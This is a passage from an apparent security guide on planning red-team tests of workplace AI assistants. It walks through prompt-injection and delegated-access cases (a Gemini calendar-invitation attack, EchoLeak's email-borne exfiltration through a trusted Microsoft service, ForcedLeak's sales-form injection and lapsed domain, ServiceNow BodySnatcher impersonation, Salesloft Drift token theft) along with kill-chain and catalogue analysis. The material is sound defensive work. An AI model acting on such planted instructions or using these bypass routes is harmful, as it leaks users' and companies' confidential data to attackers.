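The word "likelihood" is also a little misleading, because the scale measures how easy an attack would be (the researchers also call this "practicality"). It doesn't include an estimate of how many people would want to carry one out. The paper also reports no success rates, so an attack that worked once in 50 attempts would score the same as one that worked every time. Nassi and colleagues acknowledge that few such attacks had occurred outside research. They think this is one reason companies underestimate the danger, along with a mistaken belief that attackers need expensive hardware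 and expert knowledge. They are right that rarity is weak evidence of safety when an attack is this easy, but an organisation can't use their scores to predict how many attacks to expect.

### Google's response and the remaining risk

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defences. The paper includes, at Google's request, a statement from the company listing three main changes. Gemini asks the user to confirm more kinds of sensitive action, detects and removes suspicious web addresses more reliably, and uses a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google says it reran the original attacks with many variations and had the defences in place for all users before the paper came out.

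Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on the live product. But in the same statement, Google credited them with helping to "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack", and it appears to have taken the report seriously.

Nassi and colleagues estimate that good defences would reduce every scenario to medium risk or lower. They scored their own package of five defences, not what Google deployed. One of the five compares what the assistant does with and without the outside text and asks the user to confirm if the results differ. Of Google's changes, only the confirmations clearly match the package. The researchers also did not attack the repaired assistant, so their figure of 1.17 is a forecast. Google's internal tests are better evidence that the original attacks stopped working, but its statement includes no success rates, and no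 outside team repeated the tests for the paper.

Confirmations also depend on the user paying attention. A user who approves ten harmless requests a day may well approve the eleventh without reading it. A scenario-led test could measure how often staff do this, whereas a scoring exercise relies on an assumed rate.

### What attack catalogues contain

Nassi and colleagues built their list by examining what Gemini could do. Most testers will also want to consult an attack catalogue. Catalogues usually separate tactics, which are an attacker's goals at each stage (such as getting in), from techniques, which are ways of achieving them (such as planting instructions in a document). The better catalogues also include recorded cases that show which techniques were used together.

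MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, the best-known catalogue for AI. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, counts 16 tactics, about 101 techniques (170 with their sub-techniques) and 57 case studies in the release of 27 May 2026. EC-Council, a training company, gave the same totals in August and added that ATLAS lists 35 mitigations. The catalogue is growing quickly; in autumn 2025 it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases, so a test plan should state which release the testers used.

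ATLAS takes 14 of its tactics from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. It adds two more, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a copy to practise on. CyberDefenders consider these two the most important for defending AI. They may matter less for an office assistant, since the attacker in the Gemini study needed neither a copy of the model nor any unusual access to it. Testers will often need both catalogues, because a single attack path can combine a planted instruction with a stolen password. ATT&CK is larger, with 227 techniques for company systems in its October 2026 release, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

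Not every case recorded in ATLAS is a crime. One entry describes an exercise in which Microsoft's red team got an internal model to approve computing resources it should have refused. Another describes Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within about a day of its release in 2016 because users had taught it to be abusive. To help readers distinguish research from real attacks, MITRE labels each technique by maturity, which indicates whether it has worked only in research, in a demonstration on a realistic system, or for a real attacker. The label helps in choosing scenarios, especially for an organisation that can run only two or three.

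OWASP (2025), an open community of software security specialists, published a shorter list in December, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, after more than a year of work and with advice from over 100 people. Its entries are broad kinds of risk. Those described in Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) include cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others, and human-agent trust exploitation, in which an agent's polished explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action. Google's confirmations are vulnerable to the second. OWASP calls the list "a clear starting point", which is fair. It's short enough for a board to read, but it doesn't show how one risk leads to another, and it mixes causes with effects.

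The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (May 2025), written by an industry body, is more practical. It groups tests for agents under twelve kinds of threat, including misused permissions, poisoned memory and attacks that pass between agents, and suggests how to test for each. It helps more with running a test than with deciding which attacker to expect. Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (November 2026), a US government draft, defines terms for attackers' goals, knowledge and capabilities, which can help people writing a threat model agree on what they mean.

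Attack catalogues can lack detail where testers most need it. *SoK* (2026), a review of how attackers construct prompt injections, found that ATLAS covers construction in only three named techniques and one list of jailbreaking strategies. Most ATLAS entries on injection concern where the text arrives or what it is meant to achieve. A tester who tried one wording for each technique could cover the whole catalogue and still miss most of the ways an attack might succeed.

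A large catalogue can also make a threat look better established than it is. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a review of research on agents, points out that a documented threat has not necessarily been demonstrated against an agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), another review, covers attacks seen in the wild, sandbox demonstrations and theoretical proposals, and labels each attack as one of the three. It also warns that publication bias affects what it could find. Researchers tend to publish attacks that work, and companies have reasons not to disclose attacks on themselves.

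None of these lists can include the finance desk that acts on the accounts clerk's tickets without checking them, because only the organisation knows about that step. The missing check may be what allows an attack to end in theft rather than just a nuisance.

### Seven stages of an attack

A kill chain is a model that divides an attack into stages to show defenders where they might interrupt it. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to attacks that begin with a prompt, which they call promptware. Nassi is an author of both papers, so the second is not an independent check on the first. The table maps the Gemini live-video scenario to their seven stages. The stages and the account of the scenario come from *The Promptware Kill Chain*, while the controls are examples of what a test might examine.

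| Stage | In the live-video scenario | A control to test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial access: planted text enters the model's input | The assistant reads the attacker's calendar invitation | Whether strangers' invitations appear automatically |
| 2. Privilege escalation: the model sets aside limits on its behaviour | The text persuades the model that it has a different job | Whether software restricts the model after it reads outside text |
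| 3. Reconnaissance: the planted text gets the model to find out what it can reach | Skipped | |
| 4. Persistence: the text survives for later sessions | The invitation stays in the calendar, where the assistant may read it again | Whether responders find and delete it |
| 5. Command and control: the attacker sends new instructions | Skipped | |
| 6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, apps or people | The assistant opens a video-call app on the phone | Whether the user must approve the switch to another app |
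| 7. Actions on objective: the attacker achieves the goal | The attacker watches the victim live | Whether anyone notices and can stop it |

The attacker could skip reconnaissance because they already knew the product and had chosen the goal. Skipping command and control meant they couldn't change the plan after sending the invitation. It also meant that defenders couldn't detect the attack at that stage by looking for repeated contact with an outside server, a familiar sign of an intruder.

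Brodt and colleagues mapped 36 studies and incidents, dated between February 2023 and January 2026, to the same seven stages. The paper is inconsistent about how many crossed four or more stages. As of February 2026, the abstract gave at least 21, the introduction at least 15, and the summary table 22. Adding up the individual entries also gives 22. The 15 matches the total for 2025 and 2026 alone. The 21 may come from a passage that counts two five-stage attacks in 2024, while the table lists three.

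None of the 36 cases crossed more than five stages. Only one included reconnaissance, and only two used prompts for command and control. The paper describes a steady increase in the share of cases with four or more stages, from none of three in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025 and early 2026. Three cases are too few for a baseline, and the later rise, from 58% to 71%, could easily reflect the paper's choice of prominent attacks. Most of the cases are researchers' demonstrations, so the figures show what skilled people managed to do to real products, not how criminals usually behave.

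The count also depends on a generous definition of persistence. Brodt and colleagues include planted text that stays in an email or document where the assistant might fetch it again. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, reaches four stages partly on that basis. Without this weaker form of persistence, 17 of the 36 cases would cross four or more stages instead of 22. The boundaries between stages are also unclear. For the Gemini attack, Brodt and colleagues identify the privilege escalation as the model's change of role in one part of the paper and as the delayed use of a tool in another.

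The paper anticipates some of this. It doesn't claim that the threat model covers every attack or that its boundaries are always sharp, and it accepts that attackers may skip or merge stages. It offers the model as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". That is enough for planning a test. The exact number of stages matters little if the exercise makes testers consider what happens after the AI model follows an attacker's instructions.

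Defenders seem to ask that question less often than they should. Brodt and colleagues reviewed published defences and found that researchers had concentrated on the first two stages. They found only three kinds of defence against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance. Like David C, they advise organisations to plan for injections that succeed. If the testers' injections fail for several weeks, a suitable leg-up would be to give them a model that has already accepted the planted instruction, so they can test whether anything else would stop the attack.

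### Choosing scenarios for a workplace

An employer who copied the Gemini ranking would test the wrong things. The researchers scored harm to one person at home. A loss of $10,000 is critical on their scale but would be trivial for a large bank, and most office assistants don't control a boiler. Stolen emails could be much worse for a company than for an individual, because they may contain other people's secrets. None of the 14 scenarios includes the fraudster who wants the clerk's employer to pay a false supplier.

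The clerk's employer would therefore have to start from its own assets and reuse only the method. It would list what the assistant can read and change, decide what an attacker would most want, and write its own impact scale with the finance department. A catalogue would then help it find attack routes that nobody had considered. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends using one for this purpose. In the consultancy's experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise".

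A catalogue can also turn testing into a checkbox exercise, though. Knowing that testers tried 60 of 101 techniques gives a rough idea of how widely they looked, but some techniques are more dangerous than others, and the figure doesn't show whether testers tried attack paths that combine them. Recorded incidents can help testers choose which techniques to try. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts with little supervision, to find the techniques attackers repeatedly relied on. If several paths to the clerk's payment system run through the same unchecked ticket, testing that ticket is more useful than covering another dozen techniques.

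The highest-rated scenario isn't always the best one to test. If everyone already knows that the assistant can change supplier records without approval, the employer should fix that first and save the testers' fees. A test is more valuable when the rating depends on something nobody has checked, such as whether the finance desk would question an odd request or whether the security desk could trace a ticket back to a stranger's email. One way to find these cases is to have two or three people score the scenarios separately, then look at where their scores differ.

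Even a careful list will miss attacks that nobody has published. MITRE's monthly releases shorten the delay, and Cunningham and Dotter describe a new rapid-response report for major incidents, but someone still has to discover an attack before MITRE can record it. Banks can use scenario-X for such attacks. Other organisations could leave a week of the test unplanned and let the red team follow up whatever it has found.

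## Retrieval and trusted web addresses: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. An outsider could send an employee a single email, and when the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the answer could leak internal information to the outsider. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it in May 2025. The attack got past three safeguards, and Copilot lacked a fourth that might have stopped it. The published accounts explain each failure in unusual detail, so the case is worth studying before planning a test of a workplace assistant.

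### An outsider who can only send email

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study by two academics who took no part in the discovery, sets out the threat model. The attacker wants confidential information from a company's files or messages. Only employees can use the company's Copilot, and the attacker has no account there, so all they can do is send email. The victim is an employee who uses Copilot normally, perhaps to summarise recent messages or look up a project. Reddy and Gujral assume that the email reaches the victim's mailbox, which is plausible for a message that contains only text.

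Copilot can search the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim Labs' own account of the attack. When the employee asked a question, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal material. The model followed the instructions in the email, picked out sensitive information and wrote it into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser then automatically contacted that address to load an image, and the request carried the information to the attacker.

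Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they did have to use Copilot. In Ravia's account, the attack starts only when the employee asks a question that causes Copilot to retrieve the email, whereas The Decoder describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background. Aim Labs found a way to make one email seem relevant to many everyday questions, but Ravia does not say how often it worked.

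The attacker could obtain anything in the model's input for that conversation, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved, but not everything the employee could open. A question about a planned merger could therefore have exposed far more than a question about the canteen.

### The injection classifier

Microsoft used classifiers to screen incoming text for hidden instructions and keep them away from the model. Aim Labs got past them with instructions that seemed to address the employee instead of an AI. This failure is hard to blame on carelessness, since ordinary work emails are full of instructions. Ravia accepts that such a message is difficult, but not impossible, to recognise as an attack, and adds that developers have few good collections of real injections to train on.

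If the classifiers had caught the email, that attempt would have leaked nothing. But the attacker could have reworded the email and tried again, and the weaknesses further along the attack path would still have been there.

### Outside email alongside internal documents

Copilot's access depended on the employee's permissions. The employee could read both the stranger's email and the company's confidential documents, so Copilot could put them in the same input without violating those permissions. By default, no control distinguished between items based on who had written them.

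Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, but Ravia argues that the narrower term is useful because it points to a more specific defence. Developers could look for when untrusted text starts to direct the use of trusted data, instead of trying to recognise every hostile message.

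A reliable separation would have prevented the email from reaching the company's documents. The attacker might still have distorted Copilot's summary of the employee's outside mail, or extracted information from other outside emails, which can also be confidential, for example if they come from a customer or a law firm.

Aim's two published accounts conflict over whether customers could have set up this separation themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a question-and-answer page for customers, blames Copilot's default configuration and says organisations can stop Copilot from using external emails. Microsoft may have added this setting when it fixed the flaw, since Reddy and Gujral refer to reports that its patches added options of this kind. If the setting already existed, some customers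 may have been safer than Ravia suggests.

### The removal of links from answers

Copilot filtered external links out of its answers so that an employee could not send data to an outside website by clicking one. However, the filter did not recognise every valid way of writing a link, and the chat window displayed some of the links the filter missed. Some images got through in the same way, and they were more dangerous because the browser loads images without a click.

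If the filter had worked, the sensitive information would have stayed in the employee's own chat window. The model would still have followed a stranger's instructions and could have given the employee a false answer. The protection also depended on Copilot's limited abilities. Reddy and Gujral note that it could not send email on its own. A link filter would not stop an assistant that can send messages or open tickets from passing on data in those ways.

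### The list of approved web addresses

The last safeguard was a content security policy, a standard web control that lists the addresses from which a browser may load a page's content. The attacker's server was not on Copilot's list of allowed image sources, so the browser blocked the request.

Aim Labs then looked for a listed service that would contact the server on the browser's behalf, and found two, both run by Microsoft. The first worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation from the attacker, but the second required nothing from the employee. The browser sent its request to an approved Microsoft address, and Microsoft's service passed it on. The browser enforced the policy correctly, but the policy covered only the request's first destination.

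The list that Ravia reproduces has 29 distinct entries, and 11 of them approve every address under a domain. This is broad approval for services that different teams probably run for different purposes. An engineer may add a domain so that icons load, without knowing that another service there will fetch outside content.

If this list had worked, the automatic leak would have failed, but an employee could still have sent the data out by clicking on a link that the link filter had missed. That attack would have been slower and much weaker, and the employee might have noticed something odd.

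### The timeline and the severity scores

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs both disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. According to The Decoder, Aim said the full repair took five months, during which customers were exposed without knowing it. Earlier disclosure would have informed attackers as well as customers.

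GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the public record of the flaw, lists two scores. Both use version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10.

| | Microsoft | US National Vulnerability Database |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of attack | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Impact | 4.7 | 3.6 |
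| Overall score | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |

The two bodies agree that the attack works over a network, is not complex, and requires no account for the attacker and no action by the victim. They differ on whether it causes a small loss of integrity and whether it changes scope, which happens when a flaw in one component harms something under a separate security authority. Microsoft presumably treated Copilot and the data it reads as separate in this sense, while the database treated them as one system. Under the CVSS formula, the change of scope alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the loss of integrity adds the remaining 0.7.

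Microsoft may have been thinking of the altered answer when it addressed integrity. Ravia goes much further and describes a complete compromise of Copilot's "data integrity", which is odd because the attack was mainly meant to read information.

Microsoft scored a similar flaw differently a year later. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how an attacker could steal emails and files through Copilot after an employee clicks a link. Microsoft gave the flaw 6.5, this time lower than the US database's score of 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) attributes the gap to the click, which Microsoft counted as user interaction and the database did not. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) also lists the scope as unchanged and the loss of integrity as none. If Microsoft had made those two choices for EchoLeak,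 its score would also have been 7.5.

An organisation therefore shouldn't use these scores to decide which scenario to test first. A CVSS base score doesn't account for what a particular company keeps in its mailboxes or whether anyone there would notice a leak.

### Whether EchoLeak was the first case of its kind

Ravia says that, as far as the team knew, EchoLeak was the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application to cause "concrete cybersecurity damage". Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of this type in a production system.

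But nobody outside the research appears to have suffered any damage. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation in June 2025. Microsoft was well placed to look, because it runs Copilot and the leaked data would have passed through its service. In its statement in The Decoder, however, the company did not explain how it checked.

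The method was not entirely new either. The software developer Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". Aim Security would presumably reply that the earlier attacks either required a user to direct the chatbot to a malicious source or severely limited what the attacker could take. That real difference supports the narrower claim that EchoLeak may well have been the first publicly documented zero-click attack to extract such a wide range of data from a widely used workplace assistant.

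Calling EchoLeak "real-world" is misleading unless readers know that the product was real and the attacker was a researcher. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) uses a scale of evidence that separates such cases from confirmed incidents. The paper does not rate EchoLeak, but the case fits the level just below confirmed incidents, which covers unmodified real systems that behave insecurely.

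### ForcedLeak: a sales form and a lapsed domain

Three months after the EchoLeak announcement, Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, a similar flaw in Agentforce, a Salesforce product for building AI agents that work with customer records.

The attacker needed only a public form for sales enquiries, not an employee's email address. Many companies have such a form, and Salesforce can turn each submission into a customer record. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Noma's explanation that an attacker could put instructions in the form, which the agent would carry out when it processed the enquiry. Noma blamed weak checks on the model's input, a model with too much freedom, and a gap in the content security policy.

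Salesforce created the gap by letting an approved domain expire. Salesforce Ben quotes Noma's finding that the domain had "become available for purchase" while it was still on Salesforce's approved list. According to Update Gamers (2025), which carries a report from The Register, the researchers bought it for five dollars, giving them control of an address that Salesforce's software trusted.

The sales form therefore served the same purpose as the email in EchoLeak, and the lapsed domain the same purpose as Microsoft's forwarding service. However, Microsoft's list failed because the company had overlooked what its own service could do, while Salesforce's failed because the company no longer owned the domain. A test of an approved list should check who controls each entry today, when the registration runs out, and whether the service will forward requests or host material for strangers.

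According to Nudge Security's timeline, Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. On 8 September, Salesforce regained control of the domain and began to enforce a list of trusted addresses for its AI agents. Noma published its findings on 25 September. In the statement quoted by The Hacker News, Salesforce says the list is meant to ensure that prompt injection cannot lead its agents to call or generate malicious links.

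Salesforce disclosed less than Microsoft had. Update Gamers reports that it declined to say whether anyone had abused ForcedLeak. The flaw did not require a CVE number, the public identifier that EchoLeak received, and Salesforce's *Security Advisories* for 2025 include no entry for it. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* gives a severity score of 9.4, raised from an initial 9.1. That score has no published breakdown like the one for EchoLeak, so it would be unwise to conclude that ForcedLeak was slightly worse.

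### Repairs to one path and repairs to many

Willison points out that attacks like these work only on a system that has access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Completely removing any one of these would stop the theft, but most fixes remove only part of one, such as a single forwarding service.

| Repair | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost in usefulness |
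|---|---|---|---|
| Train the classifier on the new wording | The same email and close copies | Other wordings | More false alarms if the filter becomes stricter |
| Fix one listed service or renew one domain | One way out | Other weak entries on the list | Almost none |
| Enforce a short list of addresses on everything the agent writes or contacts | Leaks sent directly to unlisted addresses | Listed services that forward data, and tools such as email | Administrators must approve each source, and features fail if they forget one |
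| Keep outside text out of answers that use internal documents | Instructions in outside text that would reach internal data | Hostile text from insiders, or copied into internal files | The assistant cannot compare outside and internal information |
| Load no outside images and show no outside links | Leaks through the browser | False answers, and leaks through other tools | No previews and no links to outside sources |
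| Ask a person to approve sensitive actions | Actions that the person recognises as wrong | Careless approvals, and leaks that need no approved action | More interruptions |

The first two repairs are worth making because they are quick, but they stop only one version of the attack. In 2026, a year after the EchoLeak fix, Varonis's SearchLeak attack again used a trusted Microsoft service to get past Copilot's approved list. This suggests that Microsoft had not removed the whole class of forwarding weaknesses, although the EchoLeak fix had not simply failed, because SearchLeak began differently and required a click.

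Separating outside text from internal documents removes a class of attack paths, but it can also block useful work. A strict separation would stop the accounts clerk from the first section from asking the assistant to compare a supplier's email with the supplier's contract. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot should use internal sources by default and include external ones only when the user asks. This would protect the clerk when they ask about holiday policy, but not when they compare the email with the contract, because they then have a good reason to include the external source.

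Reddy and Gujral also propose labelling outside text so that the model treats it as information, not instructions. Labelling does not enforce the "hard separation" they describe if the model can ignore the label, and Ye and colleagues found that writing style can outweigh labels. Ordinary software could enforce a harder boundary, for example by blocking links and tools whenever the input contains a stranger's text. The clerk could then compare the two documents on screen but would have to open the finance ticket by hand.

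Salesforce has accepted some of these drawbacks. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that customers had to list every outside address their agents needed or risk disruption. A newer assistant removes web addresses by default, and Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators to approve each connected source, such as a document store. In August 2025, before the ForcedLeak disclosure, Salesforce also began to require human confirmation for actions such as resetting a password or cancelling an order. It warned customers to expect more confirmation requests.

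Matsuoka's idea of a cut set can help an organisation choose among these repairs. A cut set is a group of controls that together block every route to the attacker's goal, and it is minimal if removing any one control would reopen a route. One reliable safeguard anywhere along EchoLeak's automatic route would have blocked that route. But the clicked link was a second route, and the approved list for images did not block it. A company should therefore draw all the routes it knows about and check which of them a repair would block before paying for it.

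Reddy and Gujral attempt something similar in a table of eight defences, but its results are hard to use. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. Yet their table marks restricting Copilot to internal sources by default as failing to stop the automatic leak. They also refer once to "our tests", although they ran no experiments and elsewhere call the table theoretical. The table is better read as a list of ideas to test.

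### Detection and other gaps in the research

The published work on EchoLeak tests prevention. It does not test whether a customer's defenders would have noticed the attack.

A blue team may well have struggled to detect the attack. Copilot normally shows the sources of an answer, but the attacker's instructions made it leave out the email. Reddy and Gujral expect that the employee would have seen, at most, something like a broken image. A company that monitored its network might have recorded only a connection between an employee's browser and Microsoft, which is routine in an office that uses Microsoft software. These are inferences from how the attack worked, because nobody tested it against a blue team.

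Records of what the assistant retrieved and wrote would be more useful. Härtfelder reports in *Salesforce* that Salesforce's security layer logs every processing step in a form that auditors can check. A customer might be able to trace a leak back to a sales enquiry if the log keeps the retrieved text and someone reviews it. Noma and Salesforce have not published a test of this.

Nudge Security recommends that customers search recent sales enquiries for unusual phrasing or text that resembles instructions. After SearchLeak, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* advised administrators to watch for unusual Copilot search links and abnormal connections to Microsoft's image services. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither comes with a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. They would probably work best against attacks that resemble the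 published ones, and EchoLeak's email succeeded because it looked like an ordinary business message.

Other gaps in the evidence limit what can be concluded from the case. Ravia's report gives no attack success rate, so the attack might have worked almost every time or only for some questions. The published accounts include no independent retest of the repaired Copilot. Reddy and Gujral, working about two months after the disclosure, relied on public information and could not see Microsoft's filters.

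A company could fill part of the detection gap without recreating the attack. The control team could prepare a fictitious confidential document and harmless records showing it leaving through an assistant's answer. The team would then tell the security desk only that the document had turned up outside the company. The exercise would measure how long the desk took to find the answer that leaked the document, the question that prompted that answer and the outside message that Copilot had retrieved. The desk should also find and delete every copy of that message.

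## Identity and delegated access: ServiceNow and Salesloft Drift

The EchoLeak attacker needed no login, but in two other cases the attack depended on acting as somebody else. A researcher showed that a stranger could pose as an administrator in ServiceNow's software and give orders to an AI agent. Criminals stole the stored keys of Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them to copy records from many companies' business systems.

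Both cases involve delegated access, in which one party acts in a system on another's behalf. The accounts clerk delegates access whenever the assistant opens a ticket for them, so the ticketing system has to check that the clerk is behind the request and that the assistant is sending it. ServiceNow's software did not properly check who was delegating, and many of Drift's customers did not check who was using its keys.

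### How BodySnatcher worked

Large organisations use ServiceNow to handle IT requests and other internal work. Its older chatbot, Virtual Agent, follows fixed workflows such as resetting a password. Employees can also reach it from Slack or Microsoft Teams, through a connection called the Virtual Agent API. A newer product, Now Assist AI Agents, added agents that plan their own steps. ServiceNow extended the API so that outside software could communicate with these agents.

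Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a business software security company, found the flaw in October 2025 and named it BodySnatcher. The connection used a fixed secret to identify the outside program making a request and an email address to identify the person it was acting for. ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer, so anyone who knew it could impersonate an employee by supplying that employee's email address, without a password or a second proof of identity.

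| Part | What was wrong with it | Why it looked less serious alone |
|---|---|---|
| Shared secret | It was the same for every customer and never changed | It did not give the caller any employee's permissions |
| Account linking | An email address was enough to prove identity | An impostor could send messages but not read the replies |
| Internal workflow for starting agents | It could start any active agent, even one that nobody had made available in a chat | The caller still needed the right permissions |
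| Example agent supplied by ServiceNow | It could create records in any table | An administrator could create those records anyway |

AppOmni considers the combined risk of the secret and the account linking "relatively minimal". An attacker could have written to the support desk under an administrator's name, but the replies would have gone to an address the attacker did not control. The last two judgements in the table are inferences from AppOmni's description of the product.

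The example agent made the impersonation much more dangerous. In his demonstration, Costello posed as an administrator and had the agent create a new account with full administrator rights. Until then he could only send messages, but resetting the new account's password and logging in gave him lasting control of the platform.

ServiceNow had configured the agent to ask for confirmation before each change, but the software accepted confirmation from the same impersonated user, so the attacker could approve their own request. The real administrator had no chance to refuse. A confirmation request sent to the administrator's phone might have stopped the attack.

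The agent received what looked like an order from an administrator and carried it out. Costello did not have to trick the model into mistaking data for instructions, so training it to resist prompt injection would probably have made no difference.

### Severity, dates and repairs

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts a week later. ServiceNow published its advisory on 12 January 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in the wild.

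MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the entry for the ServiceNow flaw in the public register, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak the same score, but under an older version of the scoring system, so the two are not directly comparable. The entry describes the result as impersonation but classifies the underlying weakness as "execution with unnecessary privileges". That classification fits the agent better than the login, though fixing either would have blocked Costello's demonstration.

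The first fixed versions of Now Assist AI Agents are 5.1.18 and 5.2.19, and those of the Virtual Agent API are 3.15.2 and 4.0.4. AppOmni says the problem in Now Assist began with version 5.0.24, while ServiceNow's entry starts at 5.0.26. AppOmni also says cloud customers need not act, but ServiceNow mentions separate updates for hosted customers with "unique configurations".

ServiceNow changed the shared secret and removed the example agent. Costello calls these "point-in-time fixes", because a customer can build an equally powerful agent or connect another chat service just as carelessly. He recommends that customers require a second proof of identity when linking accounts, approve each agent before use, and switch off unused agents. ServiceNow's management tool flags agents idle for more than 90 days.

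He also warns that changing the account-linking setting is not enough, because a separate script has to carry out the identity check. A retest should therefore try to link an account without the second proof, since a tester who only checked the settings page could record a repair that did not work.

AppOmni, which sells a product for protecting ServiceNow agents, calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. That claim depends on what counts as "AI-driven", since the attack didn't require deceiving the model. The potential harm was still very large, because an administrator can read and change nearly everything an organisation keeps on the platform.

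### How a chatbot's keys opened other companies' systems

Companies put Drift, which is owned by Salesloft, on their websites to talk to potential customers. They could connect it to other business software so that enquiries reached the sales team. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations* reports that Drift worked with 58 products. One was Salesforce, where many companies keep contacts and support records.

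An administrator approves such a connection once, and Salesforce issues Drift an OAuth token. OAuth is a standard for delegated access, and a token is a string of characters that software presents instead of a password. The token is a non-human identity, and it can keep working long after the administrator has forgotten about it. Asking employees for a second proof of identity does not protect the token, because no employee logs in when the software uses it. Anyone with a copy of the token can use it unless the receiving system also checks who is presenting it.

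Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to investigate. According to the notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for its customers' connections. In its final summary, Mandiant reported that the attackers used GitHub access tokens and copied both code and stored secrets, but did not explain how they obtained the GitHub tokens.

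The attackers stole data from Salesforce customers from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's threat intelligence report on the campaign. They copied large volumes of records and searched them for passwords and keys to other services. Larsen and colleagues believe the attackers' main purpose was to collect these credentials. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the attackers manipulated the chatbot's model.

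The internet company Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed account of its losses. The attackers entered its Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several days learning how it was organised. On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. It also searched the stolen text for Cloudflare keys and found 104, which customers had apparently pasted in while asking for help. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

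### How many organisations were affected

CyberScoop reported in August that Google estimated the campaign had potentially affected more than 700 organisations. The Record's *Salesloft* attributes a stronger statement to Larsen, that Google knew of at least 700 victims. By contrast, Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) refers to possible unauthorised access to the data of "a small number of customers". The 700 might be a small share of Salesforce's many customers, but the wording is misleading about the scale.

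It is safest to say that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, because the number that lost data is less certain. The identity company Okta, for example, was a target, but the stolen token did not work there. According to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed that they were caught up in the campaign, and more than 20 of these sold security products.

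### How the companies noticed and cut off access

Salesforce says its security teams detected unusual activity. Salesloft said in its first notice that it had itself detected a problem in Drift. Neither company explains what it saw. Salesforce later alerted the security company Zscaler that unauthorised internet addresses were using Zscaler's Drift token, so the source of the requests may have been one of the signs of the attack.

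On 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that in its notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not tell them that anyone had stolen tokens. Cloudflare had no reason to think the notice concerned its own systems and learned of the theft only on 23 August.

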